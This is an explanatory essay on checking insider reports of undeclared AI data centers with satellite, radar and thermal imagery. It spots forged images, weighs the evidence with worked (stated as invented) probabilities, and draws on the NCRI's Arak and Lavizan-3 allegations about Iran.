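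A real data center can also be cold because nobody has switched it on. Epoch AI estimated that the first Omaha building began operating in April 2024, about five months after its equipment first looked complete. It thought the second had started in November 2024 but was not confident until the following April. A newly finished site could therefore look like a decoy for months while the owner waited for chips or a grid connection. The owner might also have shut the site down after hearing about the inspection.

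Radar and thermal images can't distinguish an idle site from a good steel decoy, as the last two rows of the table show, but three other kinds of evidence might. Sharp optical images can show fans, pipes and exhaust stacks that a container lacks, and archived images may show workers installing them. Repeated thermal images can reveal a site that starts up later. The inspector can also compare two radar images that a satellite took from the same orbit, because radar records the exact timing of each returning wave as well as its strength. Undisturbed ground gives a closely matching pattern in both images, while traffic on a gravel road breaks the match. Rain and growing plants can break it too, so a mismatch on the road is stronger evidence of traffic when the bare ground beside it still matches.

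### When the accuser submits a matching set

The accuser may supply radar and thermal images along with the optical one. Three images that agree look far more convincing than one, but software can now generate fake images that agree with each other.

A translation model learns from paired optical and radar images of the same places. Given a new optical image, it predicts what a radar image of the scene might look like, or the reverse. Researchers developed the technique largely for useful purposes, such as estimating what lies under cloud. Newer models handle several kinds of data at once. COP-GEN-Beta, which Miguel Espinosa and colleagues released in 2025, learned from optical, radar and elevation data and can generate any of these from any of the others. TerraMind, which IBM and the European Space Agency released the same year, does much the same with a wider range of data, including Sentinel-1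 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images.

Neither model could complete a forger's set of images for a data center. Both learned from satellite data with a resolution of about 10 meters at best, which is far too coarse to show generators, and neither generates thermal images. But the method doesn't depend on that resolution, and a forger with enough pairs of sharp images could train a similar model. A forger could also use a general image generator to make a grainy gray picture that anyone but a specialist would accept as radar.

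A specialist could detect a fabricated radar image in several ways. An optical image taken from above contains little information about the height of a wall, so the model has to estimate it, and the shift and shadow in the resulting radar image may imply different heights. The specialist can also check whether the viewing direction fits the satellite's orbit, and can ask for the full radar file, which includes the timing of the waves. A brightness-only image lacks this timing, and invented timing would have to match the operator's older images of the undisturbed ground around the site. As with optical images, a more skilled forger can pass more of these checks.

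An inspector who orders a second image separately doesn't have to outwit the forger. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a hall stands at the site. If it does, a radar image has a 95 percent chance of showing it. If it doesn't, a forger who submits a false optical image has a 90 percent chance of producing a matching false radar image.

| Who supplied the radar image that shows a hall | Chance of such an image if there is no hall | Chance that the hall exists, given the image |
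|---|---|---|
| The accuser | 90% | 51% |
| An operator the inspector chose | 1% | 99% |

The accuser's radar image raises the inspector's estimate by only about 1 percentage point, because a forger could supply one almost as easily as an honest insider. The separately ordered image is nearly conclusive because the forger has no control over it. The 1 percent allows for rare errors, such as an analyst reading the wrong coordinates. The percentages are invented, but the result depends mainly on how much more often a matching image would appear if the hall were real than if it were fake.

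The same applies to images that the accused country supplies. Its government could submit matching optical, radar and thermal images of an empty field, but their agreement would add little to its denial.

Even images from different suppliers and different sensors can share data. Some companies and researchers use radar data to fill in the cloud-covered parts of optical images. If the inspector bought a "cloud-free" optical image made this way and compared it with the original radar image, the filled-in parts would agree with the radar because they were made from it. Ordering less processed files avoids this problem.

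Images the inspector obtained separately can also be inconsistent for innocent reasons. If the optical image was taken on Monday and the thermal image on Friday, the host may have installed or removed equipment in between. The inspector should order images taken as close together in time as the satellites allow, ideally with the thermal image on the night after the optical one, and check the capture times before treating a difference as evidence of deception.

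## Weighing the insider's claim after the checks

An inspector may learn from the checks that the submitted picture is false and what really stands at the site. The inspector still has to decide whether the insider's claim is true. A false picture makes the claim less credible, but people sometimes send false pictures with true reports.

### Four combinations

A picture is genuine here if nobody has altered it and it shows the stated place on the stated date. The insider's claim is true if the organization runs an undeclared data center at that place.

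| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine picture | An employee copies a satellite image from an internal planning document | An employee misunderstands what a real building is for, or the host has built a decoy |
| False picture | An employee who knows about a real site passes on an illustration or someone else's forgery | A rival government invents the site and forges the picture |

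Someone can make a false claim about a genuine picture without lying. A driver who delivers to a large hall with its own substation might sincerely believe it is a secret data center when it is an ordinary factory. The picture then confirms only that the building exists.

A false picture can accompany a real event, as the *Tehran Times* image did. With data centers, this happens most simply when someone presents an illustration as a photograph. An employee who can't photograph the site might describe it from memory to an image generator. If the employee explains this, the picture is a form of testimony, and the inspector can compare it with the real site. But the explanation can easily get lost when a friend forwards the picture.

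Other people can also deceive an honest insider. A colleague might add equipment to a real image to make the report more persuasive. A company that suspects a leak might give each suspect a slightly different fake, to see which version gets out.

A host government could go further and plant a forgery in order to have it exposed. If it learned that an employee was about to report a real site, it could let a doctored picture reach that employee, with shadows that point the wrong way. Once the inspector announced that the picture was fake, the government would say the whole report was fake too. It could also mark the wrong location on the picture, so that the inspector found an empty field.

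The best protection is to ask what the insider knows apart from the picture. Before discussing the picture, the inspector should ask for the location from memory, the route to the entrance and the names of suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether employees know what their jobs would require them to know. For example, an electrician should be able to describe the power supply but may have no idea what the computers are doing. The inspector should also not announce that the picture is false before checking the site.

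### An invented case

Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare their large AI data centers. A contractor reports an undeclared 200-megawatt site in a former steelworks that melted scrap in electric furnaces. The attached picture, supposedly five weeks old, shows a hall, a substation, five cooling towers and two rows of backup generators.

The log below leaves out staff time. The costs and delays are invented, except that each new optical image costs $725, SkyWatch's starting price.

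| Check | Cost | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and source | None | 1 day | The contractor has only a screenshot from a colleague, with no scene identifier |
| Shadows | None | Same day | The generators' shadows point about 20 degrees away from the hall's shadow |
| Free archived images | None | 2 days | The hall has stood there for at least nine years |
| One sharp archived image | $400 | 1 day | This two-year-old image is the original: every parked truck matches, but there are no generators |
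| New optical images of the site and four dummy sites | $3,625 | 12 days | The hall, substation and five cooling towers are there, with undisturbed grass in place of the generators |
| Radar image | $1,500 | 3 days | The substation and towers return strong echoes |
| Thermal images on three nights | $3,000 | 9 days | The cooling towers are warm every night |
| Six more archived images | $2,400 | 2 days | Each of the three older images shows more than 30 trucks, and each of the three newer ones shows two at most |

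The checks take 30 days and cost $10,925. They show that someone added the generators to an old image. They also show that the site has roughly enough cooling for 200 megawatts, and that something there still produces heat although the scrap trucks have almost stopped coming.

The inspector could have saved 12 days by ordering the radar and thermal images at the same time as the optical ones. The radar image was a waste of money because no likely result would have changed the next step. Archived images had already shown workers' trucks coming and going around the same towers for years, so nobody suspected a decoy.

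### The odds

The inspector can estimate how much each result should change the chance that the claim is true. All the percentages here are invented, including the starting one.

Suppose the contractor's account at first seems 40 percent likely to be true. The inspector guesses that 15 percent of true claims come with an edited picture, compared with 40 percent of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 60 true ones and 240 false ones would arrive with edited pictures. Finding the edit therefore lowers the chance that the account is true from 40 to 20 percent. If hosts planted forgeries so often that true and false claims were equally likely to come with edited pictures, finding an edit would not lower that chance.

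Next, the inspector should treat the archived and new images of the site as a single result, because a hall that appears in one will almost certainly appear in the other. The table starts with 1,000 claims that each have a 20 percent chance of being true.

| What the images show | True claims with this result, out of 200 | False claims with this result, out of 800 | Chance that the claim is true |
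|---|---|---|---|
| An empty site | 4 (2%) | 560 (70%) | 0.7% |
| A matching industrial building | 180 (90%) | 200 (25%) | 47% |
| Something else, such as a much smaller building | 16 (8%) | 40 (5%) | 29% |

If independent imagery shows an empty site, the claim is nearly ruled out, because a 200-megawatt data center is too large to miss. Finding a matching building raises the chance that the claim is true to only 47 percent, because a forger can find a real steelworks on a free map and pass it off as the data center.

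The warm towers and missing trucks are more informative, since a steelworks that melts scrap needs deliveries. If this pattern would appear in 60 percent of the remaining true claims and 15 percent of the remaining false ones, 108 true claims and 30 false ones are left, and the chance that the insider's claim is true rises to 78 percent. The chance is no higher because the pattern could have an innocent explanation, such as the owner having leased the building to a cryptocurrency miner, whose computers also need power and cooling.

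The inputs are guesses, so the inspector should test how changing them affects the result. Each row below changes one assumption about the claims or the people who make them.

| Assumption | Chance after an empty site | Chance after a matching building |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.7% | 47% |
| The claim starts at 5% | 0.2% | 16% |
| The claim starts at 50% | 2.8% | 78% |
| Honest insiders often give the wrong location, so 20% of true claims lead to an empty site and 72% to a matching building | 6.7% | 42% |
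| Forgers are careful, so 10% of false claims lead to an empty site and 85% to a matching building | 4.8% | 21% |
| Forgers are careless, so 90% of false claims lead to an empty site and 5% to a matching building | 0.6% | 82% |

If the site is empty, the chance that the insider's claim is true is below 7 percent in every row, so the inspector can rely on that conclusion without knowing the exact figures. With a matching building, the chance ranges from 16 to 82 percent. It depends mostly on how credible the insider was to begin with and how carefully forgers choose their sites, and an inspector would know little about either.

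A planted picture could still undermine the conclusion drawn from an empty site. If the coordinates came only from the picture, and 60 percent of true claims therefore led to an empty field, the chance that the claim is true would fall only from 20 percent to about 18 percent. The inspector needs a location that the insider knows independently of the picture.

### Arak and Lavizan-3

Two allegations about Iran's nuclear program show how much depends on what the images can confirm. Both came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition coalition. Its main member, the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), seeks to overthrow Iran's government, so the coalition has an obvious motive to accuse it. The coalition also says it has sources inside the nuclear program.

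On August 14, 2002, the NCRI held a press conference in Washington about secret sites near the cities of Arak and Natanz. A fuller account, NCRI's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), placed a heavy water plant on the bank of the Qara-Chai River near Arak. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors need it to run. The account described several towers about 48 meters tall and 3 meters across, each with 70 perforated trays. It also named the front company that ran the project and gave its Tehran address.

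An analyst could check the river and the towers from above, but not the trays. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), an American research group, used the NCRI's information to find both sites and bought DigitalGlobe images of them. It concluded in December that the site near Arak appeared to be a heavy water plant under construction. Iran officially opened the plant in August 2006, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran’s Main Nuclear Facilities*.

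The match at Arak was strong evidence because few other buildings look like a heavy water plant. If 90 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones pointed to such a plant, a match would raise the chance that a claim is true from 20 percent to 96 percent. A data center in an old factory has no feature as distinctive as the Arak plant's row of 48-meter towers.

The NCRI gave the right location for the Natanz site but was apparently wrong about its purpose, which it said was to produce nuclear fuel. The institute thought a fuel fabrication plant was unlikely, and judged from the image and other sources that the site might be a uranium enrichment plant, probably one that used gas centrifuges. IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei visited in February 2003, and the agency reported that the site included a centrifuge pilot plant, according to the Arms Control Association. An inspector who dismissed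 the NCRI's claim because it got the purpose wrong would have missed an important discovery.

The NCRI's allegation about Lavizan-3 was much weaker. On February 24, 2015, the group said Iran had been enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges since 2008 at an underground site in suburban Tehran (The Washington Times, 2015). It presented satellite images from Google Maps (AFP, *Iran opposition unveils secret Tehran nuclear site*, 2015). The building in the images was real, but Iran said a company there made passports and identity cards.

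Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, and Paul-Anton Krüger found someone who had recently visited the building. In his introduction to *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (Baxter, 2015), Lewis says the visitor's account confirmed Iran's explanation. This is the most direct evidence about the building's purpose, but Lewis doesn't say which rooms the visitor saw. Someone who watched workers print identity cards upstairs would not necessarily know about an underground hall.

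Phillip Baxter, then a doctoral student, examined the satellite images and found several problems with the allegation.

| What Baxter found | Why it counts against the allegation | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No substation or high-voltage lines | A large enrichment plant needs a lot of power | A small research site would need less |
| No melted patches in the snow | Warm air from an underground plant has to escape | Little heat might escape from a small site |
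| No vehicles in more than a dozen images over ten years | A plant needs deliveries | The images cover only a few moments |
| No change to the ground since 2004 | Digging a large underground hall should leave traces | Builders could have dug it earlier |

The absence of vehicles is the weakest evidence against the allegation. If trucks were in the yard 10 percent of the time, there would be about a 28 percent chance that none appeared in 12 separate images. The power and snow arguments are stronger, but they are most convincing against a large plant, and the NCRI had described the site as a place for research and testing as well as enrichment. Together with the visitor's account, they make the allegation very doubtful but don't quite disprove it.

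The NCRI had also shown a photograph of a heavy door that it said was installed in the underground hall. According to The Intercept's *An Iranian Activist Wrote Dozens of Articles for Right-Wing Outlets* (2019), a blogger traced the picture to the website of an Iranian company that sold safes. The NCRI's American office, NCRI-US (2015), replied that the company had made the door for Lavizan-3 and photographed it in the workshop before delivery. It said its sources had supplied the picture long before the company posted it as a product sample, and that it had cropped the image to protect those sources.

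That explanation is possible, but it doesn't make the photograph much more useful. Even if every detail is true, the photograph shows a door in a workshop, which can't establish that anyone installed the door at Lavizan-3 or that there were centrifuges behind it. A catalog photograph of a cooling tower would be equally weak evidence of a hidden data center.

NCRI-US also called on the IAEA to demand immediate access to the site. An accuser who expected inspectors to find centrifuges would want a visit, but one who was bluffing could safely make the same demand, especially if Iran was likely to refuse.

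The NCRI's record helps set the starting odds for a new claim but doesn't settle any particular case. In 2010, a State Department spokesperson described the MEK's earlier claims as "some accurate, some not", according to The Nation's *What the ‘Wall Street Journal’ and the MEK Get Very Wrong*. David Albright, who heads the institute that had supported the Arak report, was skeptical of a later claim. In *New Claims on Iran Nuclear Program Questionable*, he and Stricker objected that the NCRI had provided no evidence for an alleged centrifuge parts factory.

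It can also be hard to tell where a source's information comes from. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) thought the MEK might be getting information from people connected to foreign intelligence agencies. An AI inspector who heard the same allegation from an insider and a rival government would need to find out whether one had told the other, to avoid counting a single report as two.

### Sites with little to see

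An image that would rule out a 200-megawatt data center provides almost no evidence of whether an office contains a small cluster of chips. One hundred H100s need roughly 120 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. Suppose an image would show a normal office in 98 percent of cases where the insider's claim is true and 95 percent of cases where it is false. Seeing a normal office would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to only 20.5 percent.

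In early 2019, IAEA inspectors found traces of uranium at an Iranian warehouse, according to Real Clear Defense (2019). No satellite image could have revealed those traces. An inspector might likewise have to enter an ordinary-looking building to find AI chips.

Large underground sites are often easier to see during construction. The institute's analysts could study the buildings at Natanz in 2002 because they were still under construction. Workers later covered the underground halls with 22 meters of earth, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Images of an underground data center from its construction period may be more useful than new ones.

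A true report can also arrive before there is anything to photograph. In the fall of 2003, a man walked unannounced into the office of Olli Heinonen, then an IAEA official, and told him that Iran was copying its enrichment plant underground. Hot Air's *How Iran went nuclear* (2013) describes this as Heinonen's first hint of Fordow, the plant inside a mountain that Western leaders revealed in 2009. Reports that year dated the start of construction to as early as 2006. If that date is right, a satellite image from 2003 would have shown no sign of it, and an inspector who took the empty site as proof that the report was false would have dismissed a valuable lead.

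When a site has few visible features, the inspector should spend more effort on evidence from other sources. Company names and addresses, like those in the Arak report, can lead to property records and invoices. Baker and colleagues list many people who might know about an undeclared site, including builders, security guards, maintenance workers, and staff at chip and power suppliers. A second witness who has never met the insider would be more useful than another image of the roof.

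### Choosing the next step

An inspector advising the draft treaty's council could use the following rules.

| Next step | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Drop the matter | Clear images show undisturbed ground, the alleged site is too large to miss, and the insider has confirmed the location independently |
| Order more imagery | Cloud, age or low resolution leaves the answer open, and another image could change the next step |
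| Question the host | A real building fits the claim but could also have an ordinary purpose |
| Request an on-site inspection | The host's answer conflicts with strong evidence, a second independent source supports the claim, or evidence of a serious violation may soon disappear |

An inspector who drops a case should keep the images and reopen the case if someone else reports the same site. At 0.7 percent, about seven in every 1,000 dropped claims would still be true.

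When a claim has close to a 50 percent chance of being true, questioning the host is usually better than inspecting immediately. If the council used all 20 of a country's yearly inspections on claims with a 47 percent chance of being true, it could expect to find violations on only nine or ten visits. At 78 percent, it could expect about 16. An immediate inspection is better when the host could remove the evidence while preparing its answer, for example by loading servers onto trucks, which is much faster than demolishing a building.

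Baker and colleagues discuss the same problem for AI agreements in general. They would first request clarification and then conduct a focused investigation of the suspicious site or organization. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. This would do little about a hidden site, because the verifier could confirm the shutdown only at declared sites.

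They also suggest partial penalties, so that a country can't get away with a series of ambiguous violations. A penalty would be hard to justify on a matching image alone. With a 47 percent probability of guilt, the country would be more likely innocent than guilty, and a rival could get it punished by forging a picture of a well-chosen factory.

If the council approves a visit, the inspectors need access to the right building. The IAEA visited Iran's Parchin military complex in November 2005 and found nothing unusual in the buildings it entered, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Six years later, the agency reported information that Iran had used the complex to test high explosives that could be part of a nuclear weapon.

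In the invented steelworks case, the inspector has a 78 percent estimate but still doesn't know what is using the power. The building can't move, so the inspector asks the host what the site produces, how much electricity it uses and how its raw materials arrive. The host replies that the works is still making steel at full output from scrap delivered by truck. To check this, the inspector buys one more week of daily images. They show no scrap in the yard and almost no trucks, but the cooling towers are still warm. The inspector requests a visit to the furnace hall and tells the council that the submitted picture is a forgery and that the request doesn't rely on it.
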